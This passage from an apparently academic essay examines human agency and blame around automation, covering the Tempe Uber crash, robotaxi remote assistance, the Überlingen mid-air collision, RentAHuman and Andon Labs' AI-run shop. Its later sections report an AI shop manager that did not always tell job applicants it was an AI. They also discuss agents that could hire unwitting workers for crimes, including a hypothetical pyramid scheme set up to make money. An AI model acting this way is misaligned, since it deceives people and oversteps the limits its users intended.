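However, even before the car left Uber's premises, the operator repeatedly looked down towards where she had put her phone, so a decline in vigilance during the shift can't explain what happened in Tempe. On public roads, she looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. If the job contributed to her behaviour, it probably did so over months, as uneventful trips made looking away seem safe. Uber could have tested this by checking whether her attention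 had declined since her training, but the NTSB had no such comparison.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, whereas in Elish's moral crumple zone a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In her view, the public blamed operators for failures that confusing controls and automation had also helped cause.

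The criminal cases over the Tempe crash fit this pattern. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Outside the criminal courts, Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test self-driving cars in the state.

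The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a failure to guard against their complacency. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

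These findings don't show that the prosecutor was wrong about Uber. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign blame, and an inadequate safety culture alone isn't a crime. The prosecutor also made the decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Still, the operator, who had the least say over staffing, brakes and schedules, was the only person to receive a criminal sentence.

An obvious objection is that Elish's term describes someone with little control over a system, while the operator had a great deal in some respects. She could have put the phone away. Uber banned phones and covered the ban in its training, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. A bored person's mind may wander against her will, but the operator chose to play a television show. She could also have stopped the car at any moment by touching the brake.

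Her lawyers disputed part of this account, saying that she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on a company phone. The phone in the centre console was out of the camera's view, and no jury decided the matter because she pleaded guilty. Reading the messages would also have distracted her, though it would have made Uber's role look worse.

The objection justifies holding the operator responsible for her own conduct, but not Uber's reliance on that conduct. A company that employs 254 operators in one city can expect some of them to break a rule about phones, particularly when it has already caught 18 people doing so. In a concurring statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the company complacent too, for removing the second person when everything seemed to be going well. Baum and colleagues' view that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's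 fits this case better than either extreme.

The operator is therefore only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power and a clear view of the road, but her self-control failed. Uber had made that failure more likely and removed most of the safeguards that could have compensated for it. If a sample of recordings showed that many other operators also looked away for long periods, that would suggest more of the fault lay in the job, and blaming her would seem much less fair.

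### Remote staff who answer a car's questions

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The companies that now run driverless robotaxis no longer assign anyone to watch constantly. When the software has low confidence in how to proceed, it sends a query to a remote assistant, who looks at the car's sensor data and answers. Singh and Szajnfarber would place this assistant "along the loop."

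Waymo, the leading US operator, says its remote assistance workers "are not passively monitoring" its cars, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. They give advice, which the car can reject. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car. Tesla gives its remote staff more power, and told Senator Edward Markey that they can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 and published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

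One assistant serves many cars. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though some of the cars will have been parked (Waymo, 2026). Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) gives company figures of 40 cars per operator at the Chinese company WeRide, up from ten a year earlier, and 20 at its competitor Pony AI. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still had only three cars per operator.

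Such ratios work only if the cars need help at different times. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent requests at once that the remote teams couldn't keep up, and groups of cars stood still at intersections. Tesla cited the incident as evidence that its own service was more reliable (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). But at that point Tesla still had human drivers in its cars as well as remote staff.

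A remote assistant who waits for a car's questions doesn't have to stay alert for hours in case the car makes a mistake, but she can help only if the software detects that it needs help. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. A message takes about a quarter of a second to travel between a Waymo car and an assistant abroad. At that speed, just sending the question and the answer would have taken about half a second. When there is so little time, the car has to brake by itself.

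A remote assistant also knows less than someone in the car. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to Markey's office. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software did not catch this error.

### What legislators have learned

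Markey's inquiry found that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo says it trains them in US road rules. No other company in the inquiry used staff abroad.

Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those abroad, while Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. No federal standard covers the delay or the assistants' qualifications. The findings do not show that distance or a foreign licence played any part in the school-bus incident.

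Senator Edward J. Markey's office called on the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and said he was working on legislation. Representative Buddy Carter separately asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports that none of the seven companies would say how often remote staff help their cars. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell what the job is like. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each of the 70 assistants on duty. If assistants got one question for every ten rides, each would answer three or four an hour and have time to think about them. If they got five questions per ride, each would have about 21 seconds per answer, roughly the time that Abraham's sources spent on a target.

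## Following the controller or the machine in the Überlingen collision

Uber relied on its operator to correct the car's software, but airline pilots about to collide with another aircraft must follow the collision-avoidance unit in their own cockpit, even if an air traffic controller is telling them to do something else. The rules were less clear on July 1, 2002, when a Russian Tupolev 154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev's crew had followed the controller, while the 757's crew had followed their collision-avoidance unit. All 71 people on board both aircraft died.

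### How the two units coordinate

Controllers keep aircraft apart by radio. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup for when that fails, and it needs no equipment on the ground. A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The unit uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed. Every second, it updates its estimate of the time left until that aircraft and its own are closest.

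At high altitude, the unit issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. A synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. With 35 seconds left, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and an instrument shows the rate of climb needed. The pilot has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start climbing, and should then reach 1,500 feet per minute.

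If both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange their chosen directions over a data link so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. If both units pick the same direction at once, a fixed tie-break makes one switch. Near Überlingen, both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, with the 757 lower by 50 feet or less. The units therefore directed the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb, so that their paths would not cross.

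The ground controller takes no part in this. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, explains that the designers expected crews to act without his clearance and to tell him once they had time. In 2002 he received no automatic notice of an advisory, so until a pilot reported it, he could give instructions that contradicted it.

### One controller at two workstations

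The Swiss company Skyguide controlled this part of German airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on duty that night, but one left to rest at about 11:15 p.m. Controllers in Zurich had done this on quiet nights for years, and their managers knew about it. The other controller was handling two aircraft high above Lake Constance. Then a delayed Airbus called on another frequency for an approach to Friedrichshafen, and he had to move back and forth between two workstations.

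Technicians were also working on the radar system. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes the effects. The controller didn't realise that the visual alert was off. It would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off too. A fault in the backup system kept him from reaching Friedrichshafen, and his attempts took up time and attention.

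A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about two minutes before the collision. Staff there tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They did not call the aircraft directly, because the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first. Skyguide had also assigned extra staff to the Zurich control room for the technical work, including a manager to support the controller, but nobody had told the controller what they were for.

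BFU nevertheless concludes that one controller could in general have handled three aircraft safely. To keep the required distance between the two jets, the controller needed to tell the Tupolev to descend at least 103 seconds before the collision, but he did so 43 seconds before it.

| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
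| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | | |
| 36 | | TCAS: "climb, climb"; crew starts to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; captain starts to descend |
| 33 | | Copilot points out the advisory to climb | |
| 29 | Repeats his instruction | Acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent"; captain complies |
| 19 | Gives the Tupolev the wrong position for the 757 | | |
| 13 | Misses the 757's report | | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
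| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; crew keeps descending | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

### What each of them could not see

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the 757 on their TCAS display for more than a minute, so the controller's instruction to descend probably came as a relief. They were already starting down when the TCAS advisory to climb sounded. A copilot with no duties on this flight pointed out the contradiction. The instructor in the right-hand seat, whom BFU regards as the captain, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion. He had first given it only seven seconds before the advisory, and BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first.

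The crew could not know how limited the controller's information was. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds, so he told them that the 757 was at 36,000 feet when it was already several hundred feet lower. He also told them it was ahead to their right when it was ahead to their left. And they didn't know that the 757's crew had an advisory to descend, though pilots who understood how the units coordinate could have inferred it.

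The crew couldn't settle the matter by looking out of the window either. They had seen the 757's lights from about 20 kilometres away, but at night, with nothing behind the lights for reference, nobody can judge another aircraft's height. When the controller first spoke, the whole 757 would have looked about as big as a pinhead at arm's length.

The 757's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the advisory and reached the required rate of descent within 12 seconds. Both jets were using the same frequency, so he could have heard the controller send another aircraft down, but the message didn't say where that aircraft was. That exchange also kept him from reporting his own descent until the frequency was free. He and the copilot, who had returned, then began speaking at once, just as the Airbus called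 on the other frequency, and the controller didn't hear them. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem, and turned back to the Airbus.

### Four combinations of obedience

The controller had given the 757 no instruction to descend, so its crew would have followed him by staying level. The table gives rough estimates of the vertical distance between the two aircraft in each case, based on their recorded descents and the climb rate that TCAS requires.

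| | 757 follows the controller (stays level) | 757 follows TCAS (descends) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows the controller (descends)** | About 1,000 feet | Collision |
| **Tupolev follows TCAS (climbs)** | About 700 feet | About 1,400 feet |

The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, and probably also if both had followed the controller. There was less room if one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and which of these two combinations was fatal depended on which aircraft the controller happened to call. If he had told the 757 to climb instead, the fatal combination would have been the 757 following him and the Tupolev following TCAS.

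A crew therefore can't ensure its safety by judging well, because the result also depends on what the other crew decides. Suppose each crew in such a conflict uses its own judgment, independently of the other, and chooses TCAS nine times out of ten. The two crews will then choose differently in 18% of cases. A fixed order of priority can protect them better than good judgment, because each crew then knows what the other will do.

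This argument supports having a rule, but not necessarily one that puts the machine first. A rule of always following the controller would probably have prevented this collision. So would a Russian rule for aircraft converging at the same height, which has a pilot descend if the other aircraft is on his left and climb if it is on his right. But BFU found that right-of-way rules were of no use that night because neither crew could judge the other's path by eye.

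The case for putting TCAS first is that an advisory comes only when the controller's measures have already failed or been too weak. TCAS also has fresher data than the controller and reaches both cockpits at once, while he has to speak to one crew at a time. Checking with him would use up the few seconds in which a manoeuvre still works. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, but a controller who relies on transponder replies may have trouble with such an aircraft too, and the crew would have no TCAS advisory about it to obey.

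### The near miss in Japan and the unclear manuals

Two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had nearly collided in the same way 17 months earlier. On January 31, 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were converging near Yaizu. The controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but addressed the 747 by mistake. The 747's captain obeyed, although TCAS was advising him to climb, while the DC-10's crew followed an advisory to descend. It was daylight, and the pilots saw each other in time for the 747 to dive underneath. The dive injured about 100 people on board, but nobody died.

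Pilots could find support for giving priority to either the controller or TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory, but it said so in a volume consisting mainly of technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as a system to "assist" pilots and protected their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could imply that the controller took priority.

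The Tupolev's manual contradicted itself. It described TCAS as an additional instrument and said that following the controller's instructions correctly was one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. Russia didn't require TCAS on domestic flights. The airline had fitted it to aircraft that flew to regions where it was compulsory, but had no simulator in which crews could practise responding to its advisories.

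The 757's operator had based its training on clear guidance from the US regulator and had included simulator practice with advisories. The FAA says both crews were following the procedures they had learned. That is a little generous to the Tupolev's crew, given the prohibition in their manual, but the prohibition appeared alongside a contrary order of priority, which prepared them poorly for a decision they had to make in seconds.

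### A clearer rule and a change to the software

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory whatever a controller says. ICAO revised its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. A controller who learns of the manoeuvre must not interfere with it. The controller resumes responsibility for separating the aircraft once the crew has returned to its clearance or accepted a new one.

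The rule doesn't help if a crew breaks it, so the software also needs a way to respond. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could already reverse an advisory, for example by changing "descend" to "climb, climb now". To prevent needless reversals, it did so only under several conditions, one of which was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the 757 descended at nearly the same rate and stayed less than 100 feet apart in height, so TCAS did not reverse the advisories.

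Engineers had developed a modification for this problem before the accident. When Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the collision with the modified software, the software reversed the 757's advisory. If the 757's crew had responded, the aircraft would have missed each other even with the Tupolev still descending. A later form of this change became part of TCAS version 7.1, which the European Union made compulsory for existing airliners from December 2015. Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Some pilots had misread the old wording and followed it in the wrong direction.

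### How often pilots comply

Pilots haven't always followed the rule. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that only 13% of responses to climb advisories around Boston were as quick and as strong as TCAS assumes. In 63%, pilots went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they went the opposite way. Some of them had probably seen the other aircraft and decided the advisory was unnecessary. The figures come from one area and predate TCAS version 7.1, so they are a poor guide to how crews respond now.

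The new rule did not fully end the conflict between TCAS and the controller. On June 10, 2011, a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to the Swiss investigators' findings, which Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first and then went back to following the controller.

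On some aircraft, the autopilot can now fly the manoeuvre. Airbus introduced such a function on the A380 in 2009 and has since offered it on other models. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, it stays on and climbs or descends at the required rate, while the pilots watch and can take over. This removes the delay and the risk of a pilot going the wrong way.

It also moves the pilots from in the loop to on the loop. They face a version of the standby operators' problem in Uber's test car, but a loud warning tells them when to pay attention, and they have to watch for less than a minute. The remaining danger is that a pilot disconnects the autopilot because a controller gives a conflicting instruction, so the order of priority still matters.

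### Who was held responsible

The BFU investigates accidents to prevent others and doesn't assign blame. It named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It also cited the contradictory rules and Skyguide's failure to keep its workstations staffed. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* calls Skyguide the most widely criticised party and reports that the company accepted the findings about its training and safety management.

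In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller at the controller's home. In 2006, a German court ruled that the German state was liable to the Russian airline because Germany had not validly transferred control of the airspace to the Swiss. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth received a fine.

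The convictions went further up the organisation than the one in Tempe. This seems right, since the managers had tolerated a night shift in which no colleague could notice one controller's mistake. They had also had a warning in May 2001, when the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft come too close.

### Whether pilots gave up their agency

The rule takes a decision away from the captain when it could matter most. He is responsible for everyone on board, yet he must carry out a machine's command without an explanation or time to check it. Before 2003, ICAO's procedures gave him full authority to choose. On this view, the pilot has become one more part of the system, and the automatic version doesn't need him even to carry out the command.

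The usual reply is that people exercised their agency earlier, when they agreed on the rule. Governments adopted it through ICAO, airlines wrote it into their manuals, and pilots learned it before they flew. The rule is a limit set in advance, like those a developer can write for a coding agent, except that here people set the limit for themselves. They can also change it, so it passes Baum and Laux's test for oversight. Aviation authorities revised both the rule and the software after the collision.

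However, this reply shows only that the profession and its regulators kept control, not that each pilot did. A pilot hired today had no vote at ICAO and can't negotiate an exception for herself, so for her the agreement is mostly a condition of the job. The reply doesn't work at all for the Tupolev's crew, because in 2002 there was no clear agreement for them to have joined.

A better answer is that the discretion the individual pilot lost was worth little. The Tupolev's captain was free to choose a direction, but he couldn't ensure that he would miss the 757, because that depended on a crew whose plans he didn't know. With a shared rule, a pilot who climbs can expect the other aircraft to descend. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she has more epistemic access than he had, and her action is more likely to achieve what she intends. She can also still refuse an advisory that would endanger the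 aircraft.

This answer depends on features that few other decisions have. Everyone involved wants the aircraft to miss each other. The crews have seconds to choose, their choices need to be coordinated, and the machine takes the relevant measurements better than people do. The machine's authority covers one manoeuvre and ends when the voice announces "clear of conflict". Investigators can also reconstruct a failure from the recordings, as BFU did by reading a damaged memory chip from the Tupolev's TCAS unit.

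A rule that Allegheny County's hotline workers must always follow the risk score would have almost none of these features. A worker usually has time to read the file, and she may know something that the score doesn't reflect. Her choice doesn't have to fit with a second worker's. The family and the county may want different things. If the worker screens out a report, nobody may ever learn whether that was a mistake. The family also never agreed to have its case decided by the score.

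## Doing tasks for AI agents on RentAHuman

People can take whole jobs from AI agents on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. The agent describes the task and pays for it, and a person carries it out. An airline pilot, by contrast, follows instructions from a collision-avoidance system for less than a minute, and only in an emergency.

### A cold Pepsi in Barcelona

An early listing on the site asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of Soho House Barcelona at exactly 19:30 on February 13. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the listing but doesn't report whether anyone delivered the drink.

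Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how such a job is supposed to work. Someone like David first connects an AI agent to the site. The AI agent can then search the workers' profiles by location and hourly rate and message one of them directly. If nobody stands out, it posts a "bounty", the site's word for a listing, and picks one of the people who apply.

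RentAHuman holds the money while the worker buys the Pepsi and takes it to the club. She then uploads proof, usually a photograph with a time or location stamp. If the AI agent accepts the proof, the site releases her payment in cryptocurrency, through the payment company Stripe, or as platform credit.

David is the principal, and the AI agent is his go-between. The worker can ignore the listing, but once she has bought the Pepsi, her pay depends on how software evaluates her photograph.

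### Sign-ups, listings and who posted them

By July 2026, more than 776,000 people had signed up for RentAHuman, according to the platform's own count, cited in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Registration is free, and the lawyer who wrote that commentary joined mostly out of curiosity. In March, the site had about 590,000 registered workers. One of its founders said workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or about one for every 107 people registered.

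Becher also describes how the Wired journalist Reece Rogers got no work even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour. Rogers found that startup founders were closely directing some of the supposedly independent AI agents to promote their companies. One early listing offered $100 for standing in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a gimmick.

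Two audits give a better idea of what was on offer. On February 20, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. One listing can have openings for hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings had 12,049 openings in total, exactly the number of bounties advertised on the homepage that day.

People posted 204 of the listings through the ordinary website. The other 99, about a third of the total, came through channels meant for software. Of these, 52 used an API key, a code that lets other software use the site, and 47 used a connection designed for AI systems.

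This doesn't prove that an AI agent acted alone in any of the 99 cases. A person can write a short script that posts jobs with an API key, or tell an AI agent exactly what to ask for. The 99 could also leave out some jobs posted by AI agents, because an AI agent that operates a normal web browser would count among the 204. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call a third the minimum, but this is a minimum for automated posting, and nobody knows how many of the tasks an AI agent thought up.

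Workers couldn't tell from the site's own labels whether a person had written their instructions. The site labeled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Perhaps the label referred to the account's owner, in which case it may often have been accurate.

### What workers have to prove

The second audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined what listings demand. YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman. After he removed advertisements and offers of services, 779 real tasks remained, of which 72 were labeled as requested by an AI agent or bot.

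That is 9%, compared with a third in February, but the February figure is based on how listings reached the site, while the May figure is based on labels. Going by labels, the February sample contained no AI agents.

RentAHuman advertises itself with the words "AI needs your body", and 48.5% of the tasks required physical action. About 31% required proof of the worker's identity, and 24% required workers to use or verify their own account on another platform.

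| Requirement | All 779 listings | Labelled human (676) | Labelled agent or bot (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 48.5% | 44.7% | 75.0% |
| Photograph | 37.1% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% | 17.3% | 38.9% |
| Evidence of a purchase or balance | 10.3% | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| Evidence of location | 10.7% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

A requester who can't be present, whether software or a person in another country, has good reason to want evidence. But providing it means the worker gives up some privacy, and she can't tell from the advertised price how much she will have to reveal. YeckehZaare rated each listing's demands from 0 to 5, and 56% of listings scored 4 or 5. He chose the scale and didn't ask workers whether they agreed with it. On this scale, listings from AI agents and bots were not clearly more demanding than the rest.

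The differences in the table could easily come from a few customers. Only 20 names appear on the 72 listings, and one name appears on half of them. Without the listings under that name, repeated checks are less common in the AI group than in the human group (8% against 17%). Research fieldwork, which naturally involves going somewhere, made up 30 of the 72 listings.

Neither audit used a random sample or followed anyone through a job. More than half of the 779 listings in May had already been cancelled. The audits therefore show what requesters asked for, but not what workers handed over or whether they were paid. Some of the "proof" requested may have been the task itself, since a person who wants a picture of a high-school building will ask for a photograph.

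### Who could dismiss the staff of Andon Market

A RentAHuman worker may deal with an AI agent once, for half an hour. By contrast, an AI agent called Luna has managed a small shop in San Francisco since April 1, 2026. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and recruited the staff.

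To recruit, Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews with the camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It offered some people a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless applicants asked, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

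The employees' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, claimed that Luna could "technically" fire people. Andon Labs announced on August 14 that Luna had fired someone.

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), but Luna had lost track of the handbook. Someone at Andon Labs prompted Luna to look it up and pointed out that the employee had already received warnings. Luna recommended another warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the dismissal recommendation and carried it out.

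If a human manager had recommended a warning and the owner had kept asking until she recommended dismissal, most people would say the owner had made the decision. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven AI models and said most would have done the same as Luna. This suggests that the recommendation wasn't peculiar to one model, but it doesn't show that any of them would have raised the matter without a reminder.

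Luna hired people in practice, while Andon Labs employed and paid them and had the final say on dismissing them. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, so Luna's recommendations carry some weight by default. But an employee who stayed on told Pirate Wires, in *the first human fired by ai* (2026), that it was the easiest job he'd ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". In July, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

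The staff had little authority of their own, though. Two doctors who visited in June wanted to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee in the shop wasn't authorised to accept any form of payment. The doctors then spent about two weeks arranging the purchase with Luna by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

An AI agent called Mona runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the kitchen, which had no stove. The baristas responded by putting its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and calling it the "Hall of Shame", according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

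### How software manages Uber drivers

Algorithmic management, in which software assigns work, sets pay or judges performance, is much older than Luna and affects far more people. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. They compared trips made before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which software sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

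Afterwards, the drivers earned less, waited longer between jobs and found their pay harder to predict. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%. The drivers had volunteered their records, and other things may also have changed, so the new pricing may not explain the whole decline. Still, the comparison covers far more work than any study of AI agents as employers.

Unlike a shop assistant in the middle of a shift, an Uber driver can decline work or go home. But she can't find out why one trip pays less than another, and she has no manager to ask. Warehouse workers may have even less freedom. In 2019, The Verge published documents in which Amazon described a system that tracked workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, although supervisors could override it. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity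 in a little over a year.

Luna looks more like a boss than Uber's app does, because it interviewed people and wrote them a handbook. It had less power over them, however, since their wages didn't depend on its output. RentAHuman's workers are closer to the drivers in this respect. They also choose their jobs, and software also determines what they get for them. (Lee and colleagues' term "manager", which refers to software that everyone organises their work around, fits Uber's system better than Luna.)

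### Choosing a task without knowing its purpose

Suppose a listing offers $20 for a photograph of a shop's side door. The woman who takes the job may be helping a delivery company or a burglar, and she can't tell which from the listing. She is still fully an agent in taking the photograph. Nobody has forced her to accept, she wants the $20, she decides when to go and how to take the picture, and she would admit to having taken it.

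It is harder to say whether she is also an agent in the burglary. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If he doesn't know about the poison, he pumps the water intentionally but doesn't intentionally poison anybody. Likewise, the woman intentionally photographs a door but doesn't intentionally help a burglar.

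Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives a similar answer. The woman responds to the reasons she has, and she would presumably have turned the job down if the listing had mentioned a burglary. By leaving it out, the burglar kept the most important reason from affecting her choice without having to control her.

One objection is that ordinary jobs are like this too. A courier doesn't open the parcels, and a typist may not understand the contract she is typing, yet both are clearly acting freely. So not knowing the purpose of a task can't by itself be what is wrong.

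But the courier usually knows whom she works for and has someone to ask if a parcel seems odd. On RentAHuman, she couldn't even have known from the February labels whether a person had posted the job. Because many workers compete for few jobs there, a worker who asks questions might also lose the job to someone who doesn't, and then her refusal would protect her conscience without protecting the shop.

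The worker can at least recognize when she doesn't know what a task is for. A request for a Pepsi is probably harmless, but a stranger who wants to know when a house is empty may well intend harm. If she takes the second kind of job without asking why, she is responsible for choosing to stay ignorant.

### The law's innocent agent

In criminal law, an innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime without her knowledge. In a sixteenth-century English case, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She took a bite and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. His wife was an innocent agent because she didn't know about the poison.

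Krook applies the doctrine to people who work for AI agents. A worker who does one harmless-looking part of a crime performs a physical act but lacks the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. She may lose this protection if she suspected the truth and avoided asking, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. The photographer probably isn't liable, but her defence would be weaker if the listing had offered $500 for a picture of a jeweller's alarm taken at three in the morning.

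In the legal phrase "innocent agent", "agent" means almost the opposite of what the philosophers mean by it. A textbook that Krook quotes compares the innocent agent to a puppet controlled by the guilty person. The comparison is reasonable for assigning guilt, but it describes the photographer poorly, because she chose the job and could have refused it. A court needs to decide only whether she is guilty of the burglary, and it can do that without denying that she acted.

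The doctrine shifts guilt from the worker to whoever planned the crime. This works when a burglar tells an AI agent to hire the photographer, but not when no person planned the crime. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user asks an AI agent to make lots of money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with the help of hired people who think the business is genuine. The workers are innocent, the user and the developer intended nothing illegal, and a court can't convict the AI agent.

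In the Saunders case, a man named Archer had advised Saunders to poison his wife, but the judges didn't hold Archer to be an accessory to the child's murder, because he had never agreed to it. A user whose AI agent commits a crime he didn't ask for could make the same defence, and would have a better claim to it than Archer did.

Krook proposes to close the gap by making both users and workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intention, for risks that are common knowledge. The case for applying this to users is fairly strong, since they set the goal and could have limited it. Workers had no chance to limit it, and punishing them for a plan that nobody showed them would make them moral crumple zones.

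### Experiments on orders and automation

People who act on instructions often say they didn't feel responsible. They may be making excuses, so psychologists look for a less direct measure. When a person presses a key and hears a tone shortly afterwards, she tends to judge the interval as shorter if she pressed it voluntarily. This effect, called intentional binding, is a common measure of the sense of agency.

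Emilie Caspar and colleagues used it in a 2016 study of obedience. Volunteers worked in pairs, and one of them could press a key that earned her a little money and gave the other a small fine or an electric shock. In some rounds she chose for herself, and in others an experimenter told her which key to press. A tone followed each press, and participants judged the interval to be longer when they had acted on orders. In a second experiment, participants' brains also responded more weakly to the tone when they had acted on orders. Their feeling of causing the result seems to have weakened, so they were probably not just making excuses.

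In 2018, Caspar, Axel Cleeremans and Patrick Haggard added a commander, a participant who gave the orders. The sense of agency was weaker in people who received orders. It was also weaker in commanders than in people who pressed the key themselves. In a 2022 study by Caspar and other colleagues, commanders gave orders to either a person or a robot, and their sense of agency was about the same in both cases.

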